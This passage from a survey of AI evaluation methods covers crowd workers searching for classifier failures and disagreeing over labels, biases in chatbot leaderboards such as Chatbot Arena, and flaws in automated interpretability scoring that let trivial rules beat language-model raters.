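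For the same reason, the ranking of the five methods may not carry over to sparse autoencoders. If each feature stands for one concept, its strongest activations are a better guide to its other activations, and the methods based on language models could do better. The ranking may also differ for earlier layers, where units tend to respond to colours and textures. Network Dissection did poorly on the late layers in this study, but its labels cover colours and textures well.

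### Hard words and unused units

The workers in this study had to recognise a concept that someone else had named, whereas Balayn and colleagues had workers supply the words themselves. A worker who knows fish can volunteer the word "muskellunge", but if "muskellunge" is the description, every worker who gets the task has to know what the fish looks like, and most won't.

This gives simple descriptions an advantage even when they are wrong. Suppose a unit fires for all 500 muskellunges, and nothing else, in a collection of 10,000 images that also contains 500 other fish. The true correlations are 1.0 for "muskellunge" and 0.69 for "fish". If one worker rates each image, with a 5% chance of error for "fish" and a 30% chance for "muskellunge", the measured correlations will be about 0.54 for "fish" and 0.19 for "muskellunge", so the worse description scores higher. A correction that assumes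 a single error rate for all concepts can't fix this.

Better raters could give more consistent labels. Statisticians often measure agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In the trial with known labels, kappa was 0.40 among the workers and 0.77 among three of the researchers, who rated a sample of the same images. In the main study it fell to 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, partly because some of the descriptions were too vague for anyone to apply. For a network that reads medical scans, the raters would have to be doctors, and each rating would cost far more than the $0.004 in this study.

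A description can also be perfectly accurate about what activates a unit but leave out how the unit affects the model's output. Imagine three units in the wolf classifier that all fire for snow. The first raises the score for "wolf", the second lowers it, and the third has no effect on it. Workers looking at images will label all three "snow", and all three labels will get a correlation of 1. To tell the units apart, a researcher has to change their activations and measure how the classifier's output changes. Some recent methods describe units by their effect on the output, but researchers can't use the correlation score to evaluate those descriptions, because it only compares images with activations.

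## Crowd workers looking for a model's failures

People can look directly for photographs that the wolf classifier gets wrong. Its users couldn't identify these photographs even from a correct description of every unit in the classifier. The most valuable ones to find are those it gets wrong with high confidence, because users can't see from its output that there is a problem.

Most classifiers return a probability with each answer. A careful user knows to check a photograph that the wolf classifier gives a 55% chance of showing a wolf, but hardly anyone will check a photograph of a husky in the snow if the classifier gives it a 99% chance of showing a wolf. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, call the confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" and the doubtful ones "known unknowns". In active learning, people label the items the model is least certain of, so they mostly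 find doubtful mistakes.

Random checks can find a model's mistakes, but very slowly if the mistakes are rare. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a firm that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. At most one page in a thousand contains any. Suppose the firm's classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the classifier misses one of them. To find it, checkers have to read all 20,000 pages, including about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier wrongly flagged. The firm can't rely on complaints either, since it may never hear about a hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless.

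### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk look for such pages. In the first version, workers submitted web addresses they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each mistake that trusted judges confirmed.

This didn't work well. Workers had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The researchers then let them see the classifier's answer immediately, but workers found it much easier to look for harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were not the mistakes the researchers wanted. Some workers submitted random pages and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.

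The final version had one task for offensive pages that passed as harmless and another for harmless pages that the classifier flagged. The bonus also depended on the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a mistake made with nearly 100% confidence and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. They also got a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right with only 60% confidence.

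The researchers tried this on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. For comparison, student interns checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. Such a sample contains more mistakes than a random one because it includes more pages that the classifier was unsure about. The interns found that the hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages they checked, and the adult content classifier on 16%. Among the pages that the workers submitted, the hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% and the adult content classifier on just over 25%.

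These percentages exaggerate the workers' advantage. A worker who saw that the classifier had labeled a page correctly could drop it and try another, whereas the interns had to count every page in the sample. Nobody reports how many pages the workers tried. The kinds of mistakes they found are better evidence of their advantage. In a quarter of the workers' finds, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the mistakes in the sample were borderline cases.

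Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the workers had found patterns or just oddities. They trained a new classifier on some of the workers' finds, and it did well on the rest, so the finds must have had features in common. It did poorly on the mistakes from the sample, and a classifier trained on the sample did poorly on the workers' finds, so the two methods evidently revealed different weaknesses. The researchers left open whether adding the finds to the training data would improve the original classifier, since too many extreme examples can make a model worse.

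Workers in this game had to guess where the classifier might be weak. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes giving each worker a simple rule to challenge. A program learns these rules to approximate how the model reaches its confident answers. For the wolf classifier, the rule might be "snow on the ground means wolf", and a worker who reads that will probably think of a husky in the snow within seconds. But if a rule misdescribes the model, workers will look for failures in the wrong place.

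### From single failures to a description

A developer who has a list of failures still needs to know what they have in common. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, looked for such patterns in a system that captions photographs. Its detector lists words for what is in the photograph, its language model writes 500 possible captions from those words alone, and its ranker picks the caption that fits the photograph best.

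Crowd workers examined the system's output for 1,000 photographs and judged whether each caption would be a satisfactory description for a visually impaired person. They corrected the detector's list of words, flagged captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked up to three good captions from the ranker's top ten. A program then sorted the photographs into 30 groups with similar objects, such as kitchens or baseball games. For each group, it built a decision tree, a series of simple questions about a photograph used to predict whether workers will like the caption.

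The questions can use data supplied by workers or data the system recorded about itself, and they can be about the photograph's content or the state of the components. The table shows how often the trees correctly predicted the workers' verdict.

| Information used by the trees | One tree for all photographs | One tree per group |
|---|---|---|
| Content, according to workers | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| Content, according to the detector | 62.8% | 78.6% |
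| Quality of the components, according to workers | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Confidence of the components, according to the system | 67.8% | 78.0% |

Workers were satisfied with 57.8% of the captions, so always predicting "satisfactory" would be right 57.8% of the time. A single tree based on content is hardly more accurate. The trees for separate groups do much better, but some of their accuracy comes just from the satisfaction rate in each group. In the group with trains, workers liked 77.4% of the captions, and the tree that used their content words was right 77.5% of the time. In the snowboarding group, workers liked 75% of the captions and the tree was right 95% of the time, which the satisfaction rate alone can't explain.

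Comparing the workers' words with the detector's words revealed errors in the detector. Workers liked 80% of the captions in the group that showed baseball, but only 63% in the group where the detector had reported baseball. Nushi and colleagues conclude that the detector tended to report baseball when there was none. It also reported a cat in 20% of all photographs, although only 3.8% contained one, so at least four fifths of those reports were wrong. When the detector reported a kite in the baseball group, the caption was usually wrong.

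Trees based on the system's own records predicted failures about as well as those based on workers' answers. A system could therefore warn of a likely failure before anyone saw the caption, although it would still need workers' verdicts to learn when to do so. But a warning that the detector has low confidence means little to users, who can make more sense of a pattern in the content. One such pattern in the tree was that captions often failed for kitchens with someone standing in them. Nushi and colleagues looked at these photographs and found that people preferred captions about more specific activities, such as cooking.

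In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) had workers write the explanations themselves. Their model judged whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses, with more than 99% accuracy. Each worker saw three photographs that the model had got wrong and wrote a sentence about why it might have failed. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. The workers wrote 163 of these failure reports.

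A program called Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map by meaning, so that "frames" appears near "rims" and "helmet" near "hat". A developer browses the map, collects reports that seem to describe the same problem, and writes a hypothesis, such as "the model misses glasses with clear frames". The developer can test it by running the model on new photographs of people with clear frames, or by darkening the frames in a photograph to see whether the model's answer changes.

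The tests are necessary because reports describe only failures. Suppose the model misses the glasses of 100 people out of 10,000, and 40 of the 100 have clear frames. If 4,000 people wear clear frames, the model misses 1% of them and 1% of everyone else, so clear frames make no difference. If only 400 do, it misses 10% of them and about 0.6% of everyone else. The 40 reports would be the same in both cases. Workers can also be wrong about the cause. Cabrera and colleagues point out that the people with clear frames might all have been wearing their glasses low on the face.

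Ten people with experience in machine learning tried Deblinder. Seven suggested that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, five suggested dark or tinted lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. But they had all read the same 163 reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

Retraining the model was a better test of the hypotheses. Cabrera and colleagues collected 673 photographs that matched the most common hypotheses and added them to the training data. At almost every training set size, this improved the model more than adding 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew. The result supports the hypotheses as a group but doesn't show which of them were correct.

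### Finding failures and counting them

If crowd workers find a hundred failures, we still don't know how often the model fails, because they may have tried 200 inputs or 20,000. Even if we knew the number of attempts, we wouldn't know the failure rate in ordinary use, because the workers choose inputs they expect the model to fail on.

A random sample of ordinary inputs does give a rate. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random inputs contain no failure is

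$$(1-p)^n$$

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 0.049. So if a model fails on 1% or more of cases, a sample of 300 would contain at least one failure about 95% of the time. Someone who finds none can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n. In the captioning study, workers liked every caption in the group with vegetables. The groups had 33 photographs on average, and a perfect score on that many is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 9%.

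The same 300 inputs are nearly useless for finding rare failures. If one page in 20,000 is hateful but the model labels it harmless, a sample of 300 has only a 1.5% chance of including such a page. Yet a firm that filters a billion pages would let through 50,000 of them.

Searching and sampling work best together. Suppose a searcher discovers that the wolf classifier fails on huskies in the snow. The developer then takes a random sample of such photographs and finds that the classifier gets 60% of them wrong. If photographs of huskies in the snow make up 2% of user submissions, this pattern causes failures on 1.2% of all submissions. Other patterns that nobody has found would add to that figure.

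Attenberg and colleagues' interns checked equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, so the 9% and 16% are far above the classifiers' normal error rates. The researchers could also estimate the normal rates from this sample, but they would have to weight each band's error rate by the band's share of all pages.

### When raters disagree about what counts as a failure

Someone has to decide which outputs are failures before anyone can search for them or count them. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once they knew it. That is reasonable when a model misses a pair of glasses, but people can honestly disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is rude or harmful.

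Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement among raters often reflects the item more than raters' mistakes, whereas majority voting and the method of Dawid and Skene treat it as a sign of error. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers how two terms in a medical sentence were related. All the workers agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics "the first line treatment" for typhus expressed a treatment. Another sentence said that people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Some workers chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents", because it doesn't clearly express either. A single label would hide this difference between the two sentences, so they keep the number of workers who chose each answer.

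They still try to identify careless workers by setting aside the least clear sentences and looking for workers who keep disagreeing with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker either. They report that this was more than 90% effective. They also warn against forcing people to agree. In their experience, more detailed guidelines reduced disagreement without improving the labels, because workers had to give answers they didn't necessarily believe.

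Aroyo and Welty go further, claiming that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their examples don't support this, because they show only that some sentences are ambiguous. A picture of a husky still shows a husky even if most of the crowd labels it a wolf. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, is more moderate. She accepts majority votes for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird, where people largely agree, but not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from variation, where people give their best judgement and more than one answer is plausible. She cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data on natural language inference, the task that the SNLI workers wrote sentences for.

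Suppose ten raters read a chatbot's reply, and six find it acceptable while four find it rude. A majority vote records the reply as acceptable, as if all ten had agreed. This can affect comparisons between chatbots. Suppose chatbots A and B each give 100 replies. The raters split six to four in the same way on every reply from A, while all ten find 30 of B's replies rude and none find the other 70 rude.

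| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rude replies, by majority vote | 0% | 30% |
| Share of all ratings that say "rude" | 40% | 30% |

By majority vote, A is never rude, but a reader picked at random is more likely to find a reply from A rude than one from B. The vote also discards information about who objected. The four raters who objected may belong to the group that the reply was about, in which case the reply may be fine for most users and offensive to nearly everyone in that group. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group.

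Discarding the minority's answers is right when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the raters and their mistakes are independent. Suppose the ten raters must say whether the reply contains a phone number, each is wrong 10% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If they split six to four, the majority has about a 99% chance of being right. But raters this accurate should split six to four on only about 1% of items. If they do so on many, some of them probably understand the question differently, and the requester should find out why.

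Another way to tell errors from opinions is to ask the same raters again a few weeks later. Raters will mostly make careless mistakes on different replies the second time, but those who found a reply rude will probably find it rude again. Plank notes that separating errors from real variation is an open problem, and she urges researchers to publish every rater's answer so others can work on it.

The split among raters is only a rough estimate of the split in the population. If four out of ten raters find a reply rude, that is compatible with anywhere from 12% to 74% of the population finding it rude. Aroyo and Welty needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the pattern of answers stabilized. A developer also has to make a single decision, such as whether to block a type of reply, but the split lets her choose the threshold. She can block replies that at least 20% of readers find offensive,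 whereas a majority vote fixes the threshold at 50%.

Workers may also agree because of how they are paid. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and argue that workers often give the answer they think the requester wants, because a rejection costs them money. If this is common, the datasets with the highest agreement don't necessarily have the most honest answers.

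### Crowds that compare chatbots

Much of the crowd testing of current language models happens in public contests. On the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a question and sees answers from two models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that one is better, that they are tied or that both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't affect the result.

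The site turns votes into scores with the formula that reward models use, but gives each model a single score for all questions. If A beats B in 75% of votes and B beats C in 75%, the formula implies that A beats C in 90%. But if three quarters of voters always prefer A to B and B to C, and the rest have the opposite preferences, A beats C in only 75% of votes, and no set of scores can fit all three results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) argues that using one score per model fails on Chatbot Arena when the models are similar. It also cites earlier evidence that the site's votes agree with expert judgement, so a ranking can be roughly right even though its formula is wrong.

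The people who vote choose to take part. Visitors to *compar:IA* (2026), a similar site run by the French government, are more interested in AI and digital tools than the general population. They may also write short questions to test the models instead of asking for help they need.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, instead recruited and paid 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant sent the same messages, at least three per conversation, to two unnamed models, then compared the models on four qualities and overall. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are better than volunteers. But the study provides direct evidence that the choice of voters matters.

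Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so some movement is due to chance. But chance alone shouldn't produce larger shifts for age than for politics or ethnicity, since each group contributed a similar number of comparisons. A site with mostly young visitors would give a different ranking from one with mostly older visitors, even if every vote were careful and honest.

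Developers can influence the rankings too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Testing several versions of a model and reporting the highest score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. If a company tests only one version, the average error in its score is zero.

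The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available parameters shared 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at the kind of question visitors ask, but not necessarily at anything else. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which submits models to the site and so has a stake in the ranking. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those from private tests.

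The votes vary in quality. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports on a four-day contest held online and at COLM 2026, a research conference in San Francisco. The organisers discarded 394 of 1,685 votes, mainly because the voter hadn't had time to read both answers or because the vote showed other signs of noise. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one of the two answers was off-topic. A glance is enough to spot an off-topic answer, so passing this check doesn't show that a voter read carefully enough to compare two good ones.

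More votes don't necessarily give a more stable ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes a set of 3,355 judgements from 58 people, mostly graduate students, as substantially more robust than the crowd sites, even though one of the paper's Chatbot Arena collections contains 57,477 votes. The raters' expertise may not be the only reason, because the sets cover different models.

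Voters' expectations can also change over time. Many models on Chatbot Arena are fixed versions that the public judges for months. If verdicts on such a model become harsher, the cause must be the voters, their questions or the competing models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen. If so, an answer rated good one year may be rated a failure the next, and a developer who compares failure rates from different years may mistake a change in the raters for a change in the model.

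These contests are poorly suited to finding harmful behaviour. People declared a tie 10% of the time when Petrova and colleagues asked which model was better overall, but 65% of the time when the question was about trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations give a model no occasion to do anything unsafe, so people had little to compare, though the models may also have been equally safe.

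Developers therefore also recruit people to provoke harmful answers, a practice they call red teaming. As in Beat the Machine, the testers try to make the model fail, and a judge decides whether they have succeeded. The number of successes again doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. It depends on the testers' skill, the time they have and the rules for what counts as a failure, so a model that fails more often in one exercise isn't necessarily less safe than a model that fails less often in another.

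Crowds can also help decide which failures to deal with first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), researchers had language models play characters from different demographic groups and recorded their choices in everyday situations. Members of the public then saw pairs drawn from 306 cases in which the choices differed between groups, and picked the case that more urgently needed a review for bias. More than one participant saw some of the pairs, so that the researchers could measure agreement. Each description gave only the largest difference between groups, which could make a case look worse than it was overall. Participants also had to pick one case from every pair, so the results can rank the cases by urgency but can't show how many of them people consider a problem.

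## Language models in place of crowd workers

A crowd worker with a writing task can earn the same pay in less time by pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting the result. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how common this was by repeating a summarising task from an earlier study on Mechanical Turk. They combined records of the workers' keystrokes with a classifier that tells machine-written text from human writing. By their estimate, between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model.

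Chatbots are unusually well suited to summarising, and Veselovsky and colleagues leave open how far their estimate applies to other tasks. The estimate also dates from 2023, and chatbots that accept pictures have since become common, so workers can now give them tasks with photographs almost as easily as text-only ones.

Requesters can block pasting, record typing or ask workers not to use chatbots, but a worker can still read an answer off a second screen and type it in. Attention checks help even less, because a language model doesn't skip the instructions. In 2025, Westwood built an automated survey respondent that passed such checks.

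Paying several workers to answer each question doesn't solve the problem. If three of five workers use the same chatbot, its answer wins every majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't help either, since it can't detect a mistake that most workers share.

A requester who only wants correct labels may not mind if workers use an accurate chatbot. Chatbot use does more damage in studies of what people understand. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting a model's outputs from 50% to 60%, and raises a chatbot's from 60% to 85%. If 40% of the participants secretly use the chatbot, measured accuracy will rise from 54% to 70%, and the explanation will seem to help people by 16 points instead of 10. Comparing results with and without the explanation doesn't remove the error, because the explanation improves the chatbot's accuracy more than people's.

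### Explaining and scoring a unit without people

Researchers also replace crowd workers on purpose, mainly because there are too many units for people to examine. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features each. At one minute per feature, a person would need 273 eight-hour days to examine a single autoencoder.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure, called automated interpretability, in 2023. A program runs a large collection of text through the model under study and records a unit's activation on every token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then shows a language model some passages that activate the unit and asks for a short explanation. Finally, it gives the explanation to a language model acting as a simulator, which predicts the unit's activation on every token of some test passages. The explanation's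 score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a unit's activations on the six words of "the circular bowl on the table" are 0, 50, 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the explanation is "words for round shapes". A simulator that predicts activity only on "circular" gets a correlation of 0.98. If it also predicts equal activity on "table", because many tables are round, the correlation falls to 0.58.

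Bills and colleagues applied this to the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, with GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) sampled 400 of these neurons and found an average score of only 0.16. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's explanations, checking whether a neuron activated on all the texts that referred to the concept in its explanation and on no others, and whether the neuron carried that concept in the model's calculations. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

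Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a prediction for every token and works well only with large language models. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the rater reads the explanation and a passage and says whether anything in the passage should activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the rater says whether they fit the explanation. For a unit that responds to descriptions of round things, a vague explanation such as "passages about household objects" might do well in detection if the round things in the test are mostly bowls and tables. It would do badly in fuzzing, because the marked word would be "circular", which isn't a household object.

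Paulo and Belrose score features without using an explanation. Their rater sees five short passages and has to find the one that does not activate the feature. Marks show the active tokens in the other four, and the intruder has a similar number of marks in random places. A high score shows only that the feature is clear, and someone still has to work out what it responds to.

### How closely machine raters match people

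Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the standard and accept machine raters only if they agree closely with it. They took the intruder test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the other passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. They then gave the test to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rank correlation between the human and machine scores for the features was 0.83.

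This is fairly strong evidence, because the features ranged from very clear to apparently meaningless. The human scores were also noisy, with only 10 to 20 trials per feature on average. Noise lowers a correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.83. People mostly scored higher than the model, which makes it less likely that the model was finding patterns too obscure for people to see. However, these people were researchers who work on such features, and crowd workers might have done worse.

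Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, report a much higher figure. They developed a way to train sparse autoencoders and used GPT-5-mini to score the features. To check the scores, three people recruited at a university repeated the procedure for 30 features. For each, they read passages that activated the feature, wrote their own explanation, and said which of 15 new passages would activate it. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and machine scores averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three people.

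These results are compatible because the match rate counts single answers, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features. Each person gave 450 answers, so a match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 mismatches. A feature's score is the share of its 15 passages that the rater gets right, so one mismatch changes it by almost 7 percentage points. With most of the autoencoders, GPT-5-mini got about 14 out of 15 right on average. This leaves little room for the features' scores to differ, so a few mismatches can reorder them. The sample is also small, and a correlation of 0.74 from 30 features is compatible with a true value between about 0.52 and 0.87.

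The match rate is enough to tell a researcher that most features make sense. But Jin and colleagues also compare methods of training autoencoders, and their three best methods have average scores within half a percentage point of each other, while people and GPT-5-mini disagreed on 2.7% of answers. These disagreements may cancel out over many features, but a study of 30 features from two of the methods can't show that they do. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 gave the same ranking, but both models come from the same developer and may differ from people in the same ways.

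A high match rate can also arise simply because most answers are "no". If two raters each say "yes" to a random 5% of passages, without reading any of them, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Like Fleiss's kappa, Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says "yes". The two careless raters have a kappa of 0.

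Jin and colleagues don't report kappa, but they print one of their tests, for a feature that responds to words for round shapes, and about 5 of its 15 passages plainly fit. If that is typical, chance agreement would be 56%, and a match rate of 97.3% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.94. So the many "no" answers inflate the agreement somewhat, but they can't account for most of it.

The correction makes a larger difference in a study by Lasy and colleagues. They studied language models in which some layers consist of many parallel subnetworks and send each token to only a few of them. A program wrote explanations of which tokens go to which subnetwork, and a language model rated the explanations. Human raters then repeated the task on 150 passages, with two people rating each.

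| | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and language model | 85.7% | 0.60 |
| Person and person | 80.7% | 0.49 |

By these figures, chance alone would produce agreement of about 64% between a person and the model and 62% between two people. Agreement beyond chance is moderate in both cases. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the model is at least as consistent a judge as a human rater, and the difference between the rows is small enough to be due to chance. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the model understands the explanations as people do. If two people each make independent mistakes on 15% of passages and the model makes none, each person will agree with the model 85% of the time and with the other person only 74.5% of the time. But a model that always gave the most conventional answer, right or wrong, could produce the same pattern.

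In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the numbers that a medical search system uses to match questions with documents. The result is a set of features, one of which responds to texts about bone. Five clinicians read machine-written descriptions of 30 features and rated, on a four-point scale, whether each feature would activate on a given passage. The study checked these ratings against the features' actual activations rather than a model's opinion. Half of the passages activated the feature, so answering "no" every time would have been right 50% of the time. The clinicians' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual results and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly.

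People who guessed would get 27 or more of the 30 passages right about four times in a million, so at least some machine-written descriptions work for clinicians. How often they work is much less certain, because a result of 90% on 30 passages is compatible with a true rate between about 73% and 98%. The 90% is also for the average of five clinicians, and a single clinician would probably do worse.

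The choice of features limits the result further. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 that their automatic evaluation had rated most interpretable, out of the autoencoder's 3,072. Across a wider set of features, the machine rater's predictions correlated with the truth at only 0.44 on average. The clinicians' 0.81 therefore applies only to top-rated features. It doesn't show whether people also struggle with the features that the machine rated badly, and a researcher would need to know that before discarding them. Testing people on 30 features drawn from the whole range would answer this at no extra cost.

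### When a good score hides missing cases

A machine rater can judge a feature only on the passages in the test, even if it agrees perfectly with people. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. They chose the features by taking a random sample of the roughly one million in an autoencoder and removing those that were too rare or didn't reliably activate on shortened passages, which left about a fifth of the sample.

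Of these features, 1,347 had automated scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of those activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. If such a feature were described as "harmful requests", a researcher who used it to detect them might miss most of them.

The failures could have come from the language model, if the passages it wrote didn't resemble the originals. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people a mix of passages that had failed to activate a feature, real activating passages, and passages written for other features, without saying which was which. People judged 79% of the failed passages to be indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated every passage written for another feature as weakly related or unrelated. So the features were missing cases that people would expect them to cover.

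This uses human judgement efficiently, because the program tests thousands of features and people judge only about a hundred passages to check the one step that the program can't check.

### A test that gives away its answers

Scores also depend on the design of the test. Lasy and colleagues measure accuracy with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases that the rater finds. A rater that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67 if half of the passages are true cases, but 0.26 if 15% are. One earlier method had a reported F1 above 0.8 for most subnetworks on a test with equal numbers of true and false cases. It averaged 0.38 when Lasy and colleagues applied it to another language model, using stricter instructions and a test with 15% true cases.

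Chen found a more serious problem in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes sparse-autoencoder features and their explanations. The main analysis covers 500 random features from GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored runs, nearly all by two language models from Google and Meta. In a typical run, the rater judged 20 passages that activate the feature and 5 that don't. Chen measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating passages the rater accepts and the share of other passages it rejects. The language models scored 0.838, compared with 0.5 for a rater that always says "yes".

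Chen then tried answering "yes" whenever the ninth token had a mark, ignoring both the explanation and the words. This rule scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the program builds the test. The program cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the token with the strongest activation, so that token comes ninth in 91.3% of these passages. The program then marks it, along with any other highly active tokens. The other passages have no active tokens, so the program marks places at random. But it restarts its random-number generator from the same point each time, so it keeps choosing the same places, which almost never include the ninth.

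The number of marks also reveals which passages are activating. In activating passages, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. But it sets the number of marks in the other passages by counting all active tokens, including weak ones. As a result, activating passages have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6. A rule that uses only this count scored 0.969.

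Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version of it had produced the runs. If the program had instead chosen new random places each time, about 21% of the non-activating passages would have a mark on the ninth token. The first rule's score would fall to 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant (p = 0.16). The result for the number of marks is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where the marks are.

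Other test sets give away their answers in other ways:

| Test | Rule that ignores the explanation | Score of the rule | Score of the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 GPT-2 features | "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| The same | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, 12 features of Google's Gemma 2 | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons (correlation) | Predict activity in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

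The rule for simulation works because OpenAI's files list the five passages that most activate a neuron before all the others. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it can't have used it. Chen also came up with the rule after seeing the data. The comparison still shows that a correlation of 0.16 means little on this test, since a method can beat it by telling strong passages from weak ones, even if it has no information about which words matter.

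For fuzzing, Chen gives an upper limit on the balanced accuracy (BA) of any rule g that uses only the marks:

$$\mathrm{BA}(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\right)$$

P₊ and P₋ describe how often each pattern of marks occurs in activating and non-activating passages. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same set of patterns. Suppose the ninth token has a mark in 97% of activating passages and 1% of the others. If a rule uses only that token, the difference is 0.96 and the limit is 0.98. If both kinds of passage have the same distribution of marks, the difference is 0 and no such rule can do better than 0.5 on average.

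One possible repair is to give each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one. Chen derived this method but didn't build a test with it. Lasy and colleagues already do part of it by drawing the number of marks for non-activating passages from the numbers found in activating ones. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test also roughly equalises the number of marks. But random marks will often fall on words such as "of" and "the", so a rater might pick out the intruder by these marks even if the other four passages have nothing in common.

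### Checking that the rater uses the explanation

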